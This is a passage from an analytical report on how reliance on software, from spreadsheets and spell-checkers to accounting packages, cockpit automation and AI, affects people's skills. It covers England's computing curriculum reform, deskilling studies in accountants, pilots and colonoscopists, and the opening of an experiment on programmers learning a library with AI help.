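The third failure did not come from anyone's ignorance of Excel. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper in which economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of national income. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited it often. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the published data, so they asked for the working spreadsheet. A formula that should have averaged rows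 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, which left out five countries, alphabetically from Australia to Denmark. When they corrected this and everything else they objected to, average growth was 2.2%.

Reinhart and Rogoff made the same mistake as the payroll manager, though they certainly knew how an average works. The error had a smaller effect than its fame suggests, since the short range alone lowers the figure only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Most of the difference came from two deliberate decisions. They left out some early post-war years for three countries, and they gave each country equal weight however long it had been in debt. New Zealand's single remaining year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as nineteen years of British growth. Without the spreadsheet error, those two decisions lower the figure to 0.3%.

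People make slips, such as writing a formula that stops five rows short, even when they are taking care, so "careless" is probably too harsh a word. Separating slips from ignorance is useful because training can cure only ignorance. When Panko and a colleague sorted the errors in one experiment, 23% were mechanical, such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions. The other 45% were errors of logic, which include bad mathematics and misunderstanding of the business problem as well as bad formulas. A course in Excel would not have prevented most of these errors.

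Simple checks would have caught all three failures, without any training in how Excel works. PHE could have counted its cases, and Reinhart and Rogoff could have counted the countries in their average. For gene names, Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend sorting the column, which brings any dates and numbers to the top. Knowing how Excel works is more useful after someone notices an error and has to find out why the average covers fifteen countries instead of twenty, or why a gene name has become 42430.

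### Skilled writers and the spell-checker

People who are good at a task may also stop looking for errors once software starts looking for them. Dennis Galletta, an information systems professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues tested this in a 2005 paper on Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off, and divided them by university admission test scores into stronger and weaker writers.

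The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". With the checker on, both groups did better on the errors that Word flagged, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones.

On the correct passages, both stronger and weaker writers did much worse with the checker on, because they followed its bad advice. On the errors that Word missed, stronger writers with the checker off did best. With it on, they left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers.

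The Daily Northwestern (2003) had reported more dramatic early figures for the experiment's 33 undergraduates. Stronger writers averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weaker writers averaged 12.3 and 17. The letter had only fifteen places where a student could go wrong, so the early count must have included something else, perhaps errors the students added. The results by type of error are more reliable, though they come from small groups.

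One editing session was too short for anyone's skill to decay. The stronger writers using the checker could still have spotted "role-out", and those working without it often did. The checker made writers complacent, and this affected the most skilled writers most. Word's checker has improved greatly since 2003 and misses fewer errors, but a writer who trusts it has no more reason than before to look for the ones that remain.

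### What office workers gained

Despite all these errors, spreadsheets have made possible a great deal of useful work that would not otherwise have happened. The payroll manager can find out what double time would cost by changing 1.5 to 2 and copying the formula down. Before spreadsheets, that meant working out every wage again by hand or asking a programmer. Even a spreadsheet with a mistake may be better than a guess, since many errors are too small to change the decision.

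Quick answers also led people to ask more questions. In an NPR *Planet Money* broadcast transcribed by WFAE (2015), VisiCalc's first registered owner, an accountant named Sneider, described playing "the what-if game" with clients, working out what would happen if the firm hired more people or charged a little less. The software did in seconds what had taken a person a day, which made such questions practical to ask. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, *Planet Money* counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and 600,000 more accountants.

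Those totals cannot show how much of the change was due to spreadsheets, because firms were also buying other accounting software and the American economy was growing. Nor do they show that clerks became accountants. A clerk whose main skill was adding up columns accurately would have needed much more training to qualify. But the accounting profession did not end up with less work after spreadsheets let untrained people write programs, often with errors.

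### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of this applies to vibe coders. Many also have no training in programming, they see a result almost immediately, and Fawzy and colleagues found that some never check the code before using it. Panko's explanation of overconfidence fits them too, because someone who has got an AI system to fix three bugs knows no better than a spreadsheet author how many are left.

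A formula, though, is visible. The payroll manager can click on the total and see that it covers D2 to D21, in a notation the manager already uses. Herndon and colleagues found the short range once they had the file. The code an AI system writes is usually visible too, but the clerk with the reminder program can't read it. Formulas also stay the same until someone changes them, whereas an AI system asked to alter one part of a program may rewrite other parts. Visible formulas let an ordinary colleague trace a wrong number back to its source, though they haven't made spreadsheets reliable, given how many errors the auditors find.

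An AI system can do the testing that spreadsheet authors skip. A coding agent can try the payroll with 39, 40 and 41 hours, add a twenty-first employee, and compare the number of records going in with the number coming out, in less time than the manager would need to check one payslip. An agent told to do this would probably have found PHE's missing cases on the first day. It is less likely to catch a rule that the manager left out of the instructions. If the manager forgets to mention that the night staff get double time on Sundays, the agent may omit the rule from both the program and the tests, and the program will pass. The manager may then trust that result, as Galletta's stronger writers trusted lines that Word had not underlined, and not compare the night staff's payslips with their contracts.

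## England's switch from teaching office software to teaching computing

If office workers lack explanatory knowledge because nobody taught it to them, schools could teach it. England tried this in 2014, when it replaced a school subject that often amounted to lessons in Word and Excel with one built around programming and how computers work. The campaigners behind the change mainly wanted more programmers and wanted pupils to be less bored, and the government did not set it up as an experiment. It is still probably the closest thing to a policy test of the worry about people using software they do not understand.

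### Lessons in Word and Excel

In the 1980s many British pupils first encountered programming on the BBC Micro, a computer built for education. In the 1990s the PC, which was designed for offices, replaced it. Around 2000 the government added information and communications technology (ICT) to the national curriculum in response to the needs of business. *Shut down or restart?*, a 2012 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found that many pupils learned only basic skills from ICT, such as using a word processor or a database.

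The curriculum was broad enough to allow better lessons, and the Royal Society found some inspiring ones. But according to Education Business, only 35% of ICT teachers were specialists, compared with 74% in maths. A teacher who knew little about computers could reduce the subject to office software. In Tes' *No more spreadsheets* (2012), a pupil describes ICT as "teaching the boring bits of my Mum's job". Few pupils went on to study computing, so few could become specialist teachers, and the next class got the same lessons. Exam boards also let pupils document their coursework with screenshots, which can show that a pupil got the right result but not whether the pupil understood why. The Royal Society wanted the boards to review this practice.

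Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, supported the report in a statement, complaining that most ICT lessons taught pupils how to use software but gave them little insight into how it is made, and that the workforce lacked key skills as a result. In other words, schools were teaching operating knowledge and leaving out explanatory knowledge. The Royal Society did credit ICT with producing roughly what business had asked for, a generation "at ease with the complex software used in business".

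The report divided the subject into three parts. Digital literacy is the general ability to use computers. Information technology is the use of computers in industry, commerce and the arts, including how to plan a system and manage a project. Computer science is the academic discipline, which covers programming languages, algorithms (step-by-step methods) and data structures (ways of arranging data). The Royal Society compared the three to reading and writing, English literature, and English language, respectively.

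A payroll spreadsheet illustrates the difference between digital literacy, information technology and computer science. Someone with digital literacy can type in the hours, save the file and find it again next week. Someone who knows information technology can help the firm decide whether to use a spreadsheet for payroll and who should be allowed to change the formulas. Computer science explains how Excel works out which cells to recalculate when one changes.

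Digital literacy is close to operating knowledge, and explanatory knowledge is split between the other two parts. So a pupil could learn several ways to sort a list without learning that a nightly backup can fill a disk. The Royal Society wanted schools to teach all three parts. Every pupil would learn digital literacy from age 5 to 14. From 14, pupils would be entitled to study for two GCSEs (the exams English pupils take at about 16), one on how computers work and one on how people use them.

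### The 2014 curriculum

Michael Gove, the education secretary, announced an overhaul in the same week as the report, complaining of children "bored out of their minds" by Word and Excel. The new subject, computing, became part of the national curriculum from primary school to age 16 in September 2014. It officially kept all three strands, but the exams did not. In 2015 the government announced that it would end the ICT qualifications, and once the last pupils had taken them, the only computing GCSE left was computer science, one half of the proposed pair.

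Many teachers were not ready to teach the new curriculum. The Next Web reports that some who had taught ICT through Microsoft Office had to teach themselves to code very quickly. The Royal Society's *Invest tenfold in computing in schools to prepare students for digital world* (2017) found that teachers were most confident with the parts of the new curriculum that came from the old one. The government was then spending £1.2 million a year on training existing computing teachers. The Royal Society asked for £60 million over five years to train 8,000 of them, which works out at £7,500 each.

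More schools came to offer the new GCSE. In 2017, 46% of English schools offered it, and these were larger than average and taught 70% of the pupils. By 2023 roughly two in three secondary schools offered it, according to the Royal Society's *Computing education and digital skills policy*. *The Future of Computing Education* (Kemp, Wong and colleagues, 2024), a study led from King's College London, gives a higher figure of 80% for non-selective state schools that year.

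Far fewer pupils took GCSE computer science than could have. In 2017, 11% of pupils took it. In 2025, 13% did, according to the Curriculum and Assessment Review, a government-commissioned review of the whole school curriculum. Kenney (2026) reported in *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years* that over 10,000 fewer students were sitting the exam in summer 2026 than in 2024.

One reason pupils don't choose computer science is that it is hard to get a good grade. In 2019 the typical student scored 0.72 of a grade lower in computer science than in their other subjects, and the typical girl 1.11 grades lower. The exams regulator, Ofqual, later found that small yearly changes had made the marking harsher than intended, and asked exam boards to be more generous from 2024. Enjoyment matters too. In a survey by Kemp and colleagues, 74% of the girls and 53% of the boys who had not chosen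 the subject said they did not enjoy it.

### What pupils lost when ICT went

The new GCSE grew while computing education as a whole shrank. According to Kemp and colleagues, 71% of pupils studied for some digital qualification at 14 to 16 in 2013, and 28% did in 2023. Girls made up 43% of entries for the ICT GCSE in 2015 but only 21% of entries for computer science in 2023. The change was largest for girls:

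| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Took any computing qualification, 2013 | 69% | 72% |
| Took any computing qualification, 2020 | 17% | 39% |
| Took GCSE computer science, 2025 | 6% | 20% |

Kemp and two other researchers had predicted this. Tes' *Computing exam changes are a turn-off* reports their warning that removing ICT would probably reduce the number and diversity of students with a computing qualification.

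The fall in the number of qualifications probably overstates what pupils lost. Some of the old courses were ICT technical awards, which are vocational courses taken alongside GCSEs. Take-up of these awards fell from 30% of pupils to 9% in a single year, 2017/18. The Curriculum and Assessment Review attributes the drop to the removal of one certificate, the European Computer Driving Licence, from the performance tables used to compare schools. If schools dropped the certificate as soon as it stopped counting towards their results, they may not have thought pupils were learning much from it.

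Between 2010 and 2023, the hours of computing taught in state schools fell by 28% for pupils aged 11 to 14 and by 59% for those aged 14 to 16. Schools that follow the national curriculum must teach computing to all pupils until 16, but about 80% of the staff the Review polled at these schools said that only pupils taking the GCSE were taught any after 14. A typical pupil therefore stops studying computing at 14, having had none of the old lessons in Excel and few of the new ones in programming.

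Ten of the fifteen teachers Kemp and colleagues interviewed said the new curriculum could overlook basic digital skills. A computing teacher told them that removing ICT had been "a big mistake", because children need to know how to use Microsoft Office and some could not even send an email. The schools in the study had above-average numbers of pupils taking computer science, so pupils at other schools may well have had less computing of any kind.

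It is unclear how much of this the reform caused. The number of pupils gaining the ICT GCSE had already fallen by 57% before the reform began. England had 31% fewer computing teachers in 2022 than in 2011, but Scotland, which has its own curriculum, lost 25% of its computer science teachers in the decade to 2017. People who can program can usually earn more outside teaching. According to the Royal Society's *System upgrade required* (2025), the government recently met 37% of its target for recruiting computing teachers, down from 68% between 2012 and 2017.

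### More specialists, and pupils who copy code

An organisation can get by if only a few people have fallback skills, so a reform that taught more to fewer pupils might still have made workplaces safer. There are signs that England is producing more specialists. Entries for A-level computer science, which pupils take at about 18, rose fourfold between 2013 and 2023. Much of this rise came from pupils switching from the ICT A-level, which the government also abolished. But combined entries for the two subjects also rose by about half, from 11,415 in 2015 to 17,204 in 2023, according to the Royal Society. The number of students starting computer science degrees in the UK also rose by half in the decade to 2023, to about 21,000.

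Some of the pupils left out seem happy with that division of labour. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Future of England's Computing Curriculum* (2026) draws on discussions with 50 students and 18 teachers. One student thought that everyone should learn Word or Excel, but that networking and setting up printers should be left to people who want to specialise. This is reasonable if a specialist is available, but schools can do little to ensure that the clerk's medical practice has one.

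Another student said, "I can code a bit, but I don't know how to use Excel properly". The new lessons had left this student without some operating knowledge, and it isn't obvious how much explanatory knowledge they had provided instead. A third complained of "just sitting and copying code most of the time". A pupil who copies a program from the board and sees it run gains only operating knowledge, much like a pupil who follows instructions for making a pie chart. Pupils who learn a programming language instead of Excel gain explanatory knowledge only if they have to work out why a program fails, which takes time and a teacher who can do it too.

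The Royal Society had asked for digital literacy for every child as well as computer science, and England might have managed both with the hours and teachers it had in 2010. With far fewer hours and teachers, anything schools added was likely to displace something else. The episode shows that teaching explanatory knowledge to everyone takes a lot of time and staff, and that trying to do it without enough of them can leave many people with less operating knowledge too.

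England's switch provides little evidence about whether the old ICT lessons did harm at work, because nobody has measured whether the people who took them made their workplaces brittle. The Review cites a survey in which 23% of businesses had gaps in basic digital skills and 37% in advanced ones. The survey covers workers of all ages and relies on what employers think their staff lack. It doesn't record how long a firm takes to recover when its software fails. A better study might give the same broken spreadsheet to people who left school before and after the reform, although the older group would have had more years at work to learn. Children who started the new curriculum at 11 are now about 23, so enough of them have jobs to make such a study possible.

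### Growing up with devices

The evidence is against the idea that children pick up digital literacy just by using phones and computers every day. The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) tests how well 14-year-olds use computers to find, manage and present information. According to ITPro's *What does computer literacy mean in 2025?* (2025), its latest round, in 2023, found that digital literacy across the EU was low and falling. These pupils grew up with smartphones. Because the result covers the EU, it can't be an effect of England's reform, and it suggests that English pupils might have got worse at basic tasks even if England had kept ICT.

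Using a phone gives people practice in a narrow set of actions. Photos open in the photo app and documents open in the app that made them, so someone can use both for years without seeing a folder or learning that the files are stored in one. The same person may not know what to do when they have to choose where to save a file on an office computer. Daily use teaches people what they need to know to operate a device, and designers work hard to keep that to a minimum.

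David Weinstein, chief executive of KayOS, told ITPro that computer literacy is "no longer about learning file paths or control panels" but about guiding AI systems. He is partly right, since a coding agent can find a file its user has lost. But the clerk with the full disk would still have to decide whether to let an agent delete the backups, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what a folder is.

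### Lessons in using AI

England is rewriting the subject again. The Review recommended replacing GCSE computer science with a broader computing GCSE and explicitly including AI in the curriculum. On 30 November 2026 the government opened a consultation on a draft. Its new GCSE would combine programming and computer science with practical skills in data, AI and making digital products, according to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul to “equip young people for their fast-changing future”* (2026). Children of all ages would learn to spot misinformation and recognise how algorithms and AI-generated content affect what they see.

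This is close to the combination the Royal Society asked for in 2012, but in one exam instead of two. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026) proposes to test the core practical skills on screen, which could improve on screenshots if pupils have to find and fix a fault. If they only have to produce a given result, the exam will again reward operating knowledge.

The plans could also repeat what happened to ICT. Around 2000, schools set out to prepare children for office work but ended up teaching them the software that offices then used. Word and Excel changed slowly, but a lesson on how to word a request to the AI systems of 2026 would be useless long before pupils sit the first exams for the new GCSE. Teaching will start in September 2029, so pupils on a two-year course will sit those exams in 2031. Because of this risk, the Review advised keeping references to particular products to a minimum.

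ICT failed despite a good curriculum, because teachers who did not know the subject taught only the parts they could manage. A review of AI teaching that the Royal Society commissioned in 2025 found that over half of UK teachers already use AI for planning and marking, but most lack the training or confidence to teach about it. Existing courses tend to focus on technical topics such as coding and algorithms, and the Society worries that students will become competent users who are unaware of AI's effects on society.

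A teacher without training is more likely to make the opposite mistake and show pupils how to get an answer from a chatbot, which takes five minutes to learn. It is harder to teach them to check the answer, or to ask the chatbot for explanations instead of having it do the work, a choice that early experiments suggest affects what people learn. One of the London students told the Raspberry Pi Foundation that pupils needed to understand how AI works, "not just be told not to use it".

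## How a skill fades when software does the task

People forget even what they were taught well if they don't use it. Most adults once passed an exam in some school subject they could not now explain. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used this example in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who look after automated industrial plants and cockpits. She argued that automation takes over routine work, leaves people the rare hard cases, and removes the practice that those cases require. Researchers on automation still start from this argument.

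### What automation leaves to people

Engineers who automate a plant may regard the human operator as inefficient and unreliable, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But the operator still has to do whatever the engineers did not know how to automate. Bainbridge divided this remaining work into watching the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it goes wrong.

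An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. By the time this operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They also gain this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing whether they work, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. In the early 1980s, the people watching automated plants had often run them by hand, and some worried that the new systems were "riding on their skills". The next generation of operators would never have had those skills. This report calls the first generation's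 problem skill erosion and the second's never-skilling.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, which is why the plant installed it.

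Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. One remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Another was practice on a simulator, though this can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

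### Seven years of software that worked

Bainbridge wrote about control rooms and relied on other people's experiments. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same thing in an office. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They had set out to ask about automation in general, and found the case by accident when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them. The researchers call the firm AccComp and the software FAMSyst, and have changed everyone's name.

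The task was to account for fixed assets, which are things a business keeps for years, such as buildings and machines. The business spreads each asset's cost over several years, and the amount it writes off each year is called depreciation. Tax rules may allow a different amount from the one in the accounts, so the accountant has to track the difference.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. The client writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts for ten years, while the tax rules allow a quarter of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax figure is €25,000, which is €15,000 more than the accounts figure. In the second year it is €18,750, and the total difference grows to €23,750. From the fifth year the tax figure is smaller, and the total difference starts to shrink. If nobody tracks this for several years, the accounts and the tax reports stop matching, and it is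 hard to find out why. The law gave little practical guidance, so accountants learned the difficult cases by doing them.

AccComp installed FAMSyst in 2008. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The software then worked out the figures, filled in a copy of the tax form, and received updates whenever the law changed. Sue, an accountant with long experience of fixed assets, said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

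The firm did take precautions. It appointed one accountant as "key user", who went to outside training and passed on what they learned. The software's help function, on the F1 key, showed how it had handled an item. The accountants were also supposed to check each report before sending it to the tax agency.

The staff came to send the reports without checking them, and they rarely pressed F1. Amy often stopped listening during internal training because the rules were already "thought out behind the software". When the tax agency queried a report, Mary copied the software's suggested answer into the reply. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points as well as Sue had, so part of what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call skill erosion was never-skilling.

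In 2015 senior managers decided to run all the firm's accounting on one system. They replaced FAMSyst with a general package that had no special functions for fixed assets, without realising how much the accountants had come to depend on the old software. The accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. The key user, who was unhappy with the decision, soon left, and hardly anyone else still had the expertise.

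Some months later, clients and the tax agency started asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences. FAMSyst had always done this automatically, and Amy said the accountants hadn't really known that it did, or that anyone needed to. Their worst gap was not knowing that the step existed, because they could have looked up how to do it if they had only forgotten.

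Clients asked, "How can we trust your figures now?" AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who traced the differences with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

The accountants regained their skills slowly. They studied old client records that were still in FAMSyst, worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had calculated its figures, and read the manual and the tax law. The firm held workshops on example cases, made training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving, and the firm tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps again.

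### How reliability fed the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with four feedback loops, two of which make burdensome work easier. In the first, accountants pay close attention to the work and become more skilled, which reduces the burden but takes a long time. In the second, they rely on the software, which reduces the burden immediately.

The other two loops are vicious circles. In the first, when relying on the software causes no trouble, accountants become complacent, pay less attention and lose skill. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. The second involves the firm's managers. Reliance saves time, so the firm performs better, and managers see no need to insist on training. AccComp encouraged accountants other than the key user to take outside courses but did not require it, and never assessed their fixed-asset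 skills.

The researchers adapted this model from a pattern described by the management writer Peter Senge. In their example, a tired person can drink coffee or sleep better. Coffee works immediately, so the person puts off improving their sleep and comes to need more coffee.

FAMSyst did this damage because it was so reliable. Before 2008, errors and unclear items in the reports regularly led to exchanges with the tax authorities, and the accountants had to work out what was wrong. The software removed most of the errors, and with them the feedback that Bainbridge thought knowledge depends on. Software that made an obvious mistake every month would have served the clients worse, but the accountants would probably have kept checking.

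The help function could have protected the accountants' skills, because it showed how FAMSyst handled each item. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that it also encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look up an explanation whenever they needed one. They never seemed to need one while the figures were right, and the team leader later said they should have used the function more. AI systems will also explain their work if asked, and the programmers in Anthropic's trial who asked for explanations did well on the later quiz. But like the accountants, a user whose program already works has little reason to ask.

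The evidence for the loops themselves is limited. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills, they were describing events from memory, and nobody had tested them before or after. Other accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their work, which makes it plausible but does not show that complacency came before the loss of skill. A new system and the loss of the key user might also have caused errors in a fully skilled team, though such a team would have known that depreciation differences existed.

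### Which skills pilots keep

Researchers can test pilots more directly, because a simulator lets them switch off the automation safely. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All had trained to fly by hand using only the basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it even sometimes.

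The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. When they flew an arrival by hand without computer guidance, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses. They had more trouble holding their speed after abandoning a landing, when a pilot is especially busy, but Casner and colleagues describe the overall problem as "rustiness".

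The pilots' mental skills had declined more. The researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation and had the pilots steer by radio beacons, a method all of them had learned and none still practised. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but many then lost track of where they were or what they had to do next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing if they could not see the runway, and three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a significant error.

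The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but were worse at working out what it was. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft approach a stall, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

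Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had a similar fear about simulators.

About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds wander. But some pilots may be less attentive than others, which would explain both the wandering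 and the errors. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they could not tell how well any of them used to navigate.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that this kind of skill fades. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

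Bainbridge expected both physical skill and knowledge to fade. The pilots' results suggest that knowledge fades first, at least when people learned the physical skill thoroughly. A pilot flying without automation has to keep a mental picture of where the aircraft is and where it should be going. Casner described this to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". Most office skills are of this kind. For example, tracking depreciation differences over several years is more like navigating than holding an aircraft level.

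### Doctors who sometimes had AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor looks. In 2025 a Polish study of such a system received wide attention as evidence that AI makes doctors worse at their job.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was switched off, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points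 (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that heavier workloads could have made the doctors tired or hurried. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could partly be regression to the mean (unusually high results tend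 to be followed by more ordinary ones). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause and calls the finding "an early signal".

The results on days with AI are another reason for doubt. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully on all days.

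The fall is also hard to explain by lack of practice. Each doctor still did an average of about 34 of the unaided colonoscopies in the second period, down from 42 in the first. AccComp's accountants, by contrast, had relied on their software for seven years. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to skill erosion, and a doctor might correct it much faster.

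Later research has been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because the Norwegian study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres instead of patients with an adenoma.

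| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but they were no better afterwards than before once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The study was too small to rule out a modest decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

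A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), also found no decline in how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI system. The three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors who still do many colonoscopies without AI are losing the skill. We can't tell from them what would happen to doctors who had AI every day for seven years.

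### When losing a skill is a gain

People often lose skills to technology and are better off for it. Many drivers of automatic cars could no longer change gear smoothly, and few mind. Practising a skill they don't need would take time they could spend on a more useful one. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the accounting firm, cites evidence that workers who rely on business software may know less about the task but make up for it by knowing more about the software.

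AccComp's accountants could argue in their defense that FAMSyst did the work correctly for seven years and gave them time for other things, and that the trouble started only when managers took it away. Sue insisted that there had been no danger, because the software worked. The researchers don't report how much time the firm saved or what the consultants cost, so the firm may well have come out ahead.

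But the accountants could not count on keeping FAMSyst, and what they knew about using it lost most of its value when the managers removed it. For seven years they were also legally responsible for tax reports containing figures that some of them could not have checked. According to the 2018 account, misconduct in tax reporting can lead to extra tax for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

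Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that workers can lose obsolete skills, but think the loss is a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they do not sufficiently understand. This suggests testing whether a skill is obsolete by asking whether the worker is still answerable for the result. A driver is answerable for where the car goes but not for which gear it is in, and if the gearbox fails, the driver will usually notice and can take the car to a garage. An accountant responsible for a tax report has to be able to tell whether it is right.

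An accountant who leaves the arithmetic to software needs less skill than one who does the whole job by hand, but still needs to know that depreciation differences exist and where each figure comes from. When the head of AccComp's accounting centre asked one of the accountants where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

Pilots need to keep more of the old skill because they are responsible for the flight and cannot stop mid-flight to wait for help. Doctors who always have AI might need less, but they are responsible for the patient and still have to be able to find the polyps that the AI misses. Allan Tucker, an AI professor also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, anticipates the question "who cares if more cancer is identified" and replies that an unsupervised AI system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale.

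Managers can't easily tell whether workers still have a skill while software does the task. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for more visible signs: whether people know what steps the software carries out, keep up with the rules of their field, and check the results. A firm could also adapt Bainbridge's idea of running the plant by hand for part of each shift. For example, each accountant might calculate one client's depreciation by hand once a year and compare it with the software's figures. At AccComp, anyone who tried this would probably have found the depreciation differences in the first year.

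## What studies of programmers using AI have measured

Researchers have tested the skills of programmers who use AI, whereas nobody tested AccComp's accountants before or after their seven years with FAMSyst. But the experiments on programmers usually last only an hour or two, which is long enough to see whether people learn something new but too short to see an old skill fade, so nearly all of them are about never-skilling.

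### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, an Anthropic trial. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts a slow job, such as fetching a record from another computer, and does something else until the result arrives. The programmer writes `await` wherever the program has to wait, and decides what should happen if a job fails. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

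After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete answer if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

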